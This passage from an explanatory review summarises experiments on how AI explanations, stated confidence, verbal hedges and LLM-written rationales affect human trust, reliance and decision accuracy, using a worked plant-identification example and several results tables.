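*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found a similar gap between how people perceived explanations and what adding them did. People who thought the AI explained itself well also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.71. Adding explanations made people look more at that part of the screen, but did not significantly change their trust scores, how much advice they accepted or how confident they were in their decisions. The correlation alone might have led a designer to expect better explanations to raise trust.

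### Do explanations help some people and harm others?

Explanations could help some users and harm others even if their average effect is near zero. Researchers often measure a trait called need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking. People with more of it might read explanations more critically.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, tested this by reanalysing data from 242 people in two of their earlier experiments. Participants decided whether to approve loan applications or accept job candidates, and everyone saw an AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw a local explanation, which showed how much each feature of the application had contributed to the answer. Others saw a model-centric explanation, which used rules or a summary of the model's general behaviour. The analysis included only people who saw an explanation, so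 it cannot show whether either kind is better than none.

When the AI was right, people made more correct decisions with local explanations. The regression coefficients imply that accuracy rose from about 49% to 59% when the AI's confidence was low, and from about 73% to 81% when it was high. However, on a yes-or-no question, being correct when the AI is correct means agreeing with it, so an explanation that made people follow all advice more often would have produced the same improvement.

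Cau and Spano also looked at cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Local explanations made people with a low need for cognition less likely to copy the mistake, but people with a high need for cognition more likely to. They suggest that analytical people may engage more deeply with the explanation and convince themselves that the AI is right.

That finding rests on only 133 decisions, with a p-value of 0.041. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the percentages in the paper's text do not match its regression coefficients:

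| Share who copied the AI's mistake | Text: model-centric | Text: local | Coefficients: model-centric | Coefficients: local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low need for cognition | 28% | 11% | 81% | 62% |
| High need for cognition | 17% | 24% | 67% | 80% |

The direction of the effect is the same in the text and the coefficients, but people usually resisted the AI's mistakes according to the text and usually copied them according to the coefficients.

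In their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted in advance that need for cognition would change the effect of the drawn path in large mazes, but they found no clear evidence that it did. In an unplanned analysis of medium mazes, the path made less difference to people with a high need for cognition. Skill may also matter. Casolin and colleagues found weak evidence that their explanation designs differed in their effect on reliance only among people whose unaided accuracy at least matched the AI's. A product team would need stronger results than these before showing different explanations to different people.

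### The placebo problem

People can act differently just because they are given an explanation, so comparing an explanation only with no explanation does not isolate the effect of its content. Similarly, patients can improve after taking a pill with no active ingredient, so medical researchers give the comparison group a placebo.

*Beyond Satisfaction* traces the idea of a "placebic" reason to a 1978 study by Langer and others, who found that people would accept an excuse with little content if the inconvenience was small. It also describes later experiments with computer systems. Eiband and others found that explanations made a system that recommends healthy choices seem more trustworthy, but empty explanations had the same effect. Pias and others found that empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In Lai and Tan's experiment on hotel reviews, highlighting random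 words produced about 70% of the real heatmap's gain in accuracy.

In this invented example, the plant app is right about 80 of 100 shrubs, and the designer tests it on three groups of hikers. The first group sees only the app's answers, the second sees a plausible overlay that carries no information about the shrub, and the third sees the real overlay.

| | Answer only | Empty overlay | Real overlay |
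|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 56 | 64 | 68 |
| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Final score | 62 | 68 | 73 |

Without the middle group, the real overlay would appear to produce 11 extra correct decisions. The empty overlay produces 6 of these by making hikers follow the app more often, whether it is right or wrong. Only the other 5 depend on the content of the real overlay. If the app's accuracy dropped below 50%, the placebo effect would make decisions worse.

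Empty explanations do not always increase trust. According to *Beyond Satisfaction*, Liu found that they did when people thought a human had provided them, but not when people thought a machine had. Nourani and others found that meaningful and meaningless heatmaps had significantly different effects on people's confidence.

*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) provides a stronger counterexample. It tested classifiers that were 97%, 76% and 3% accurate, with faithful explanations, random ones or none. Explanations did not raise reported trust in any classifier, and they lowered it in the most accurate one. The content of the explanations did seem to affect behaviour with the 76% classifier, where people showed the most trust when explanations were faithful and the most mistrust when they were random. Explanations made no difference with the 3% classifier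 because people did not trust that classifier anyway. In the maze experiments, too, hard-to-follow written directions led to about as much over-reliance as no explanation.

These results also show that the choice of placebo matters. Random highlights can look absurd and make people suspicious, and a real explanation will then seem better even if its content is of little use. *Beyond Satisfaction* therefore distinguishes placebic explanations, which add nothing new, from random, misleading or false ones. In its Social Security experiment, 189 people learned when retirees should start claiming payments. After each practice question, one group read a placebic explanation, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". Another read an actionable one, which said that a person with a long lifespan should file later to increase the monthly payments. The third group saw only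 the right answer.

On a later test without help, the average error was 2.52 years after actionable explanations, 3.05 after placebic ones and 2.87 after none. The error after actionable explanations was thus 0.53 years lower than after placebic ones, a statistically significant difference, but only 0.35 years lower than after none, which was not significant. Test bonuses, which depended on accuracy, were significantly higher in the actionable group than in either of the others. The experiment measured learning, not reliance, but the same issue would arise in a study of reliance. If a placebo distracts people, comparing the real explanation only with the placebo can exaggerate how useful the explanation is. An experiment therefore needs a group with no explanation as well as a placebo group.

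A good placebo for highlighted features would match the real highlights in colour, area and position on the screen. One option is to use highlights the model produced for a different case, provided they do not look obviously out of place. Researchers could check this by asking a separate group of people to rate how plausible each version looks.

### Asking people to answer first

An explanation's effect can also depend on when people see the AI's advice. In a one-step workflow, they see it together with the case, and in a two-step workflow, they see it only after committing to a first answer. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) compared these workflows with and without explanations in *Not All Trust is the Same*.

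Participants imagined working in a university support office. They saw data on 15 second-year students, including grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debt, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was wrong about four of the 15 students, an accuracy of 73%. The explanation listed the three features that best matched the AI's answer and highlighted them in the student's record. Participants received no feedback until the end, when they also completed a trust questionnaire.

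In total, 298 people completed the study, with 72 to 78 in each of the four groups. People in the two-step groups were right 67% of the time before they saw the advice. Final accuracy across all groups was 73%, the same as the AI's, so the experiment found no complementary performance.

Reported trust and reliance were only weakly related. People's trust scores had a correlation of 0.25 with both the share of the AI's answers they agreed with and the switch rate in the two-step groups. Differences in trust therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in agreement. Agreement and switching were much more closely correlated, at 0.70. Spillner and colleagues conclude that questionnaires and behavioural scores measure different things, though trust probably has some influence on reliance.

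The two-step workflow increased over-reliance, multiplying the odds that people would agree with wrong advice by about 1.6. Overall agreement rose less clearly (p = 0.06), which suggests that the workflow affected agreement with wrong advice more than agreement with right advice. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance in either workflow. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked through a case were more open to the AI's answer. However, only four cases had wrong advice, and every participant saw the same four, so a different set might give a different result. The measure of over-reliance also includes people who reached the same wrong answer before they saw the advice.

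Explanations affected reported trust differently in the two workflows:

| Average trust (1 to 5) | No explanation | Explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step workflow | 3.25 | 3.09 | −0.16 |
| Two-step workflow | 3.20 | 3.34 | +0.14 |

The researchers found that the difference between −0.16 and +0.14 was statistically significant. Each change has a standard error of about 0.1, so neither is clear on its own. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an explanation's effect depends on the workflow than that explanations lower trust in one workflow and raise it in the other. It cannot show which group's trust was better calibrated, because the AI was equally accurate in all four groups. One possible reason for the pattern is that people who have already formed an opinion can see whether the explanation mentions the features they used, and may trust an AI that seems to reason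 as they do.

The increase in over-reliance conflicts with *To Trust or to Think*, an influential 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. They tested "cognitive forcing", interface designs that make people think before accepting advice. People had to wait for the AI's answer, choose whether to see it, or answer first themselves. According to Spillner and colleagues, answering first reduced over-reliance more than a one-step workflow with an explanation did, and people generally reported lower trust. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the forcing methods also reduced reliance on correct advice, so they may have made people warier without making them better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

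Other comparisons also favour answering first, at least on some measures. Spillner and colleagues describe one study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they answered first, and another in which people performed better with the two-step workflow than with a one-step workflow that included an explanation. These studies differ from the student-support experiment in their tasks, participants and comparison groups, so it is hard to say why the results conflict. Incentives may be part of the reason, since Spillner and colleagues paid a flat £3 for an imaginary decision, and the maze experiments suggest that people check advice more carefully when right answers earn them more.

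The conflict makes reliance harder to measure. RAIR, RSR and the switch rate all require people to commit to a first answer. If doing so changes how people treat advice, these metrics describe behaviour that the measurement has altered. A randomised comparison remains valid within the two-step workflow, but its result may not apply to a product that shows the advice immediately. For example, an overlay might improve RSR in a study where hikers identify each shrub before they see the app's answer. Hikers using the finished app would see the answer and the overlay together, and might use the overlay differently.

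Spillner and colleagues recommend evaluating a design in the workflow where people will use it. They see the two-step workflow as most useful early in development, for finding out where people's judgement complements the AI's. A team could also run both workflows, with and without the explanation, as Spillner and colleagues did. If the explanation has a similar effect on final answers in both, the team has more reason to use the two-step scores to interpret that effect.

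Researchers can also recruit a separate group to answer the same questions without any AI. Suppose hikers in a one-step workflow accept 60% of the app's wrong answers, and hikers without the app make the same mistakes 45% of the time. The app then adds a net 15 percentage points to the error rate on those shrubs. Nobody has to answer twice for this comparison, but researchers can't use it to tell which individuals changed their minds.

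### Matching explanations to the user's trust

Most experiments give a participant the same kind of explanation throughout. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether it is better to change the explanation as the user's trust changes. Participants each answered 30 questions in a two-step workflow. After each question, they learned the right answer and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Members of the public answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose between four diagnoses for simulated patients.

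Trust predicted how people treated the next piece of advice. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher. The correlation between trust and the switch rate was between 0.80 and 0.95. These correlations are not comparable with the 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found, because Srinivasan and Thomason averaged all the decisions at each level of trust before calculating them, which removes most of the variation between people.

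They then tried two kinds of explanation. When trust was 4 or lower, the AI gave a supporting explanation, a few sentences in favour of its answer. When trust was 9 or 10, it gave a counter-explanation, with one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. A language model wrote both kinds in advance. The main experiments covered science questions with a well-calibrated AI, science questions with an overconfident AI, and diagnoses with a well-calibrated AI. The ranges below show the differences across these three settings from groups that received no explanations.

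| | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error it targeted | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% |
| Total inappropriate reliance | Fell by 9–38% | Fell by 19–36% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | Rose by 10–19% | Rose by 8–20% |

The often-quoted reduction of 38% is therefore the best result from one setting, and applies only to moments when trust was low.

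Total inappropriate reliance is the share of right opposing advice that people rejected (1 − RAIR) plus the share of wrong opposing advice that they accepted (1 − RSR). It falls only when people get better at telling right advice from wrong. In a later experiment with a real language model, the total at moments of low or high trust was 83.5% without explanations and 68.2% with them. The gap between following right advice and following wrong advice therefore grew from about 17 points to 32.

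Showing explanations on every question worked less well. Supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy, and counter-explanations made people do worse when their trust was high and the AI was overconfident. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that constantly showing supporting explanations exposes people to many misleading ones, which reduces their trust in the explanations.

A replication would need larger groups, since each condition had only 30 members of the public or 20 doctors. It would also need to compare everyone assigned to each condition, because the main significance tests covered only moments when trust was already low or high. Those moments depended partly on earlier events in the session. For example, if supporting explanations restored some people's trust, those whose trust stayed low might differ from the people with low trust in the comparison group. Results across all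 disagreements were also mostly favourable, but for the experiment on supporting explanations, Srinivasan and Thomason did not test whether these results were significant.

A placebo group would be particularly valuable because people who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before making a final decision, so the benefit could come partly from the delay. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause with no explanation also reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low. This is some evidence that supporting explanations do more than slow people down, but the message appeared before the advice rather than after it. A fairer comparison would use a text of the same length, with the same delay, that gave no reason for or against the answer.

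The method also has to work where nobody reports their trust after every decision. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the AI's recent accuracy and other features of the session, but their best estimate correlated with people's ratings at only 0.51. In many products, users also can't find out straight away whether a decision was right, so their trust may change differently.

Finally, a replication should vary the quality of the AI more widely. The rule takes into account whether trust is low or high, but not whether that level is justified. The AIs in the main experiments were right 64% to 71% of the time on the sampled questions, so very low trust was often a mistake. If an AI were usually wrong, low trust would be justified, and a persuasive supporting explanation could make people trust it too much.

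## Experiments on stated confidence and accuracy

A designer can show users a system's overall accuracy, its confidence in each answer, or its record on similar past cases. The three are easy to confuse because each usually appears as a percentage. The model calculates its confidence internally, but its record is based on checked outcomes, so the two can differ for the same case.

Suppose the plant app correctly identifies the shrubs in 48 of 50 clear photographs and 32 of 50 blurry ones, or 80 of 100 overall. Without the app, hikers correctly identify 70% of the shrubs in either group. A hiker who knows only the app's overall accuracy should accept every answer, because the app is right more often on average, and would score 80. If its overall accuracy were 60%, the hiker should ignore the app. Overall accuracy can therefore help hikers decide how much to rely on the app in general, but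 not which answers to overrule.

Now suppose the app shows how often it has been right on similar photographs: 96% for clear ones and 64% for blurry ones. The hiker can accept the app's answers on clear photographs and use their own judgement on blurry ones, for an expected score of 48 + 35 = 83. The hiker still can't tell which 18 of the app's answers on the blurry photographs are wrong, because the app shows 64% for all 50.

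### Five ways of communicating performance

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared all three disclosures in one experiment with 272 people. Participants read a short profile of a Californian and decided whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. They practised on 10 profiles and then judged 40 for a bonus, with feedback after every answer. The AI judged 32 of the 40 correctly.

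One group had no AI, and another saw only the AI's answers. A third also learned at the start that the AI was 80% accurate, and a fourth saw its confidence in each answer. The last group saw the AI's accuracy on similar individuals along with its overall accuracy. To calculate the accuracy on similar individuals, the researchers trained a decision tree on the AI's successes and mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and the display showed the share of each group that the AI had judged correctly.

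The researchers chose the AI's eight mistakes so that its confidence and record were low enough (under 80%) to warn people on four and misleadingly high on the other four. The table gives the odds that people followed the advice, relative to the group that saw only the AI's answers.

| | Correct decisions | Right advice | Wrong advice, misleadingly high figure | Wrong advice, usefully low figure |
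|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | | | |
| Advice only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Record on similar cases | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

As the plant example would suggest, showing people the AI's overall accuracy raised the odds of following right and wrong advice by about the same amount, and decisions barely improved. Showing confidence and the record made people follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice that came with a low figure, but it also made them more likely to follow the AI's confident mistakes.

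*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article about physicians by some of the same researchers, draws on a controlled study with 272 participants, and its description of that study matches this one. It concludes that showing the AI's record on similar cases improved decisions, while stating its overall accuracy did not. It adds that the record on similar cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident".

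The original data support the first conclusion better than the others. People who saw the record scored significantly higher than people with no AI, but the researchers recruited the no-AI group separately, and the comparison mixes the effect of the record with the effect of the advice. Compared with advice alone, showing the record added 2.5 points and showing confidence added 3.5, each with a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, so confidence did at least as well as the record. When the AI was confident but wrong, showing the record did less harm than showing confidence, though the difference was not significant, and people who saw neither resisted those mistakes best.

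Participants' ratings of the AI, including how much they trusted its suggestions, did not differ significantly between the groups. The 2026 article infers that calibration develops through exposure rather than explanation. That is possible, but every participant received feedback, so the experiment cannot show how much the feedback contributed. Physicians may also use a record differently from the participants, who were members of the public guessing incomes.

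### Following confidence without deciding better

People can respond sensibly to an AI's stated confidence and still make no better decisions. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports this result from an early experiment in which 72 people predicted incomes. Participants answered first and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. Half saw a message that the model was correct "N times out of 10" on similar individuals. N was the model's rounded confidence, not a count of past results, but the researchers had checked that the model's probabilities closely matched its real success rates.

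When people were shown the AI's confidence, they switched to its answer more often if that confidence was above 80%. Without this information, they switched about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern held even for people who had to decide whether to delegate to the AI without seeing its answer. Zhang and colleagues describe this as better trust calibration, though they measured reliance. Final accuracy did not significantly improve.

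Their explanation is that the same cases were hard for people and the AI. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own and the AI 75%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. People rarely disagreed with the AI when its confidence was high, so the message had few disagreements to affect. When its confidence was low, people who kept their own answer were often keeping a worse one. If the AI is 60% confident, overruling it makes sense only for someone with a better than 60% chance of being right about that case. Confidence may have helped in Behzad and colleagues' experiment because unaided people there were almost as accurate as the AI. The 2020 experiment also had only nine people in each of its eight groups, so it could have missed a modest gain.

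The comparison therefore involves both people's confidence in the AI and their confidence in themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found evidence that confidence in the AI can distort self-confidence. They asked 270 people to predict incomes in three stages of 40 questions each, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. Participants stated their confidence in each of their answers. In the middle stage, they did this before seeing the AI's answer and confidence for that question. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%.

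In the second stage, people's average self-confidence moved closer to the AI's, and some of the shift remained in the third stage. Their accuracy stayed at about 64%. Three-quarters of them were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence level made them more overconfident. In the first stage, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but by the third stage the correlation was almost zero. Feedback on each answer weakened the shift.

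This would mean that an AI with well-calibrated confidence can leave its users with poorly calibrated confidence in themselves. When the AI acted as an adviser, people who misjudged their own chances of being right rejected more of its correct advice and made less accurate final decisions. However, everyone in the experiment worked with the same AI. Comparing them with a group that saw no confidence figures, or one that saw an AI whose confidence averaged 60%, would show how much of the shift came from the figures and how much from practice at rating oneself.

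### When the stated confidence is wrong

In an earlier study, *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence does not match its accuracy. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, choosing from three options for each, and randomly assigned them to three groups. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

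| | Confidence averages 60% | Confidence averages 70% | Confidence averages 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of adopting the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

When the AI's stated confidence was 10 points too high or too low, people lost about 40% of the benefit of its advice. Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI recognised the problem, and 26% of those with the overconfident one. Ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the three groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect, which was obvious in people's behaviour.

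In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback during practice. About three-quarters of the people with a miscalibrated AI now recognised that it was miscalibrated. But they also trusted its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. People with the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice but also rejected more of its right advice, and their results did not significantly improve. They apparently took the warning as a reason to doubt the AI in general, though it would have been more useful to subtract about 10 points from each confidence figure.

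Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, report a much larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered, saw a scripted AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could then revise their own. The AI answered 10 of the puzzles correctly. Eight puzzles had labels the researchers called calibrated, meaning high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. Seven had the reverse, and five had medium confidence.

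| | Calibrated labels | Miscalibrated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy (95% interval) | 20 points (18 to 23) | 2 points (0 to 4) |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Average rating of usefulness (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

The two biases are the odds ratios that Campagner and colleagues use, and "conservatism" is another name for self-anchoring. The 6.29 comes from right answers labelled as low confidence. People who had started with a wrong answer usually kept it in those cases, but they usually gave it up when the right answer was labelled as high confidence.

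The 18-point gap does not measure how much a designer could gain by calibrating a real model. A calibrated AI is wrong one time in ten when it states 90% confidence. Fregosi and colleagues would count each of those mistakes as miscalibrated, because their definition depends on whether the particular answer was right. The experiment therefore compares cases in which the confidence label happened to match whether the answer was right with cases in which it did not, and no product can show users only the first kind. The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order.

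The results are better evidence of how readily people follow a label. Only eight of the 15 high or low labels correctly indicated whether to rely on the advice, barely better than chance over the whole session, but people still followed them. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 compared with 1.87), a much bigger difference than calibration made.

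### Uncertainty in words

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 404 people on how users respond when a language model expresses doubt. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered people's confidence in the system and their agreement with it, and made their own answers more accurate. Kim and colleagues attribute the improvement to less over-reliance on wrong answers, although this explanation comes from an exploratory analysis and some over-reliance remained. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

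Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm quite sure it's". Replacing "pretty" with "quite", which a developer might regard as a matter of style, corresponded to a difference of 40 percentage points.

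People also disagree about what confidence means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*. Some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already double-checked the answer, so they didn't need to verify it. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

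Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 people a chatbot's response about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Depending on the group, the response came with some form of stated confidence, with sources or with neither. These indicators slightly affected how accurate and trustworthy people found the response, and the effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct. The experiment measured impressions rather than decisions, but it suggests that indicators matter most when users never find out whether the answer was right.

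More detailed displays of uncertainty can have unexpected drawbacks. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared showing uncertainty for the whole output with showing it for smaller parts. Marking uncertainty on individual tokens, the word fragments that make up a model's text, increased people's agreement with the AI without helping them detect errors. When uncertainty was marked on relations, people clicked fewer links and ran fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the AI's stated uncertainty instead of checking.

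Words of doubt can improve discrimination only if they appear more often in wrong answers than in right ones. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones when they weren't asked to hedge. A hedge is therefore a warning sign, but about three-quarters of the wrong answers had none. The hedges had an AUROC of 0.56, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half.

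In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) tested how much more effective hedges could be if they were in the right places. In their task, a person describes a puzzle piece, and an AI picks a piece and places it on a board the person cannot see. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and judged whether the AI had chosen the intended piece. With the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones.

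The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece to each message, and a hedge to moves they knew to be wrong. Acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of right moves. But when the hedges depended on the model's own uncertainty, which had an AUROC of only about 0.55, people deferred to them without making better decisions. The researchers warn that such hedges can do more harm than good. An experiment in which researchers place every hedge by hand shows what a perfect signal could achieve. A designer who cites it still has to show that the product's signal is good enough.

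### A tested display on new cases

All of these designs depend on the figure being right for the cases that users face. A confidence display is calibrated if, among all the answers marked 80%, about 80% are right, and likewise for every other value. To measure this, researchers often sort answers into bands by confidence and calculate the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy in the band − average confidence in the band|.

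In Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle task, a model was right 53% of the time, but the probabilities it attached to its own output averaged 97%, a calibration error of 0.44. Asking the model separately how likely each piece was reduced the error to 0.15. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* notes that reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to compute for language models than for earlier predictive models.

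A confidence display needs a low calibration error to be useful, but a low error is not enough. If the plant app were right 80% of the time and showed "80%" beside every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but the display would be no more useful than a statement of overall accuracy.

Calibration is a property of a model on a particular set of cases, so it can fail when either changes. In the table below, the app still displays the figures from its original test, which were 80% overall, 96% for clear photographs and 64% for blurry ones. Hikers judging without the app are still right 70% of the time. They follow the app whenever the displayed figure is above 70%, so those who see only the overall figure always follow it.

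| 100 shrubs | App right, clear photos | App right, blurry photos | Hikers who see overall accuracy | Hikers who see the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 48 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 80 | 83 |
| More blurry photos | 24 of 25 | 48 of 75 | 72 | 76.5 |
| Autumn leaves | 30 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 55 | 65 |
| Updated model | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 85 | 80 |

When hikers take more blurry photographs, the app is right only 72% of the time, so the overall figure of 80% becomes wrong. The record for each kind of photograph is still correct and useful. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' model was 84% accurate on ordinary test data but only 75% accurate in their experiment, because they deliberately included more low-confidence cases. A label reading "84% accurate" would have overstated the model's accuracy in the experiment by 9 points. The message about similar individuals would have stayed valid,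 because choosing cases by the model's confidence should not change how often it is right at a given level of confidence.

Autumn is worse for the hikers, because the app's accuracy falls within each kind of photograph while the display stays the same. Hikers who trust the record now score 65, less than they would without the app. Poelitz and colleagues found a real example of this failure. When the available pieces included some that were easily confused with the right one, the models' error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but their stated uncertainty barely changed.

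In the last row, the developer has improved the app from 80 right answers to 85, but the score of hikers who see the old record falls from 83 to 80 because they still overrule the app on blurry photographs, where it is now better than they are. A display that passed its test with the old model therefore needs a new test after the update. A new record also requires cases with known answers that were not used to train the model. Behzad and colleagues' model was right 90% of the time on its training data and 80% on new data, so a record compiled from the training data would have overstated its accuracy.

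## Experiments on explanations written by language models

Older AI products gave reasons only if a designer built a way to produce them. A language model usually adds a paragraph of supporting detail to its answer without being asked. Software calculates highlighted features from the model itself, though imperfectly, while a written explanation is more text that the model generates. This text is fluent whether or not the answer is right, and it may not describe how the model reached that answer.

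Language models can also defend wrong answers about as convincingly as right ones. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT why the correct answer to each of 12 factual questions was correct, and then why the incorrect answer was correct. People rated how well each response justified its answer on a scale from 1 to 7. Explanations of right answers averaged 5.52, and those of wrong answers averaged 5.51.

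### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Those ratings come from an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight two-option questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. For each question, they saw one response from a fictional language model called Theta, which was right half the time. Each response gave an answer, either alone or with an explanation, three links to sources, or both.

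| | Answer only | Explanation | Sources | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Difference | −11.0 points | −4.6 points | +5.2 points | +3.0 points |
| Overall accuracy | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. The increase was larger for right answers, so overall accuracy rose slightly, but the difference between the two increases was not significant. Sources made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, and the difference between those effects was significant. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence for sources than for explanations as a way to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

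The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible. This is why people agreed with the bare answer more often when it was wrong. Over-reliance would probably be lower on ordinary questions than the table shows.

The best design also depends on how accurate the AI is. If people kept agreeing with the AI at the rates in the table, explanations alone would lead to better decisions than sources alone when the AI was right more than 75% of the time. Sources and explanations together would lead to better decisions than sources alone when its accuracy was above 57%.

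Most people (189 of the 308) never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong and links were available, people were right 37% of the time if they opened one and 24% if they did not. Careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may not have caused the whole difference. All the links were real and relevant, and Kim and colleagues warn that fake or irrelevant sources could do harm by making a response look more trustworthy.

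Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One response claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. However, only three questions had contradictory explanations, so other features of those questions could account for the difference. Kim and colleagues suggest detecting contradictions automatically and highlighting them for users. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so the experiment can't show how often such highlights would lead people to reject right answers.

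### When more text adds only confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that an answer from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o was right. With the models' default explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' internal probabilities had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

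A second experiment, with 179 of these people, varied the length of the explanation. Some responses gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Others added a short explanation or a long one, with a median length of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at judging whether those answers were correct. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for responses with no explanation, and the statistical analysis moderately favoured no real difference.

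The responses in this experiment also sounded sure or unsure regardless of the model's confidence, which misled people and probably lowered the scores at every length. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers did not. Recognising a doubtful answer didn't help much because people rarely knew a better one. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

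A test of a long rationale needs a placebo text of similar length, even if the rationale raises both accuracy and confidence. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers evaluated how far something could be trusted, in a task with 12 questions. Explanations from a language model raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. This average improvement could mean that the volunteers judged the reasoning well, or that they followed a good model more often.

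### The most popular format

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question-answering in each format, then inserted a single mistake into some of the solutions. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for mistakes in six versions of the same problem and chose their favourite format.

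| Format | Favourite of | False alarms on correct solutions | Inserted mistakes located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |
| A direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| The most common result of several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |

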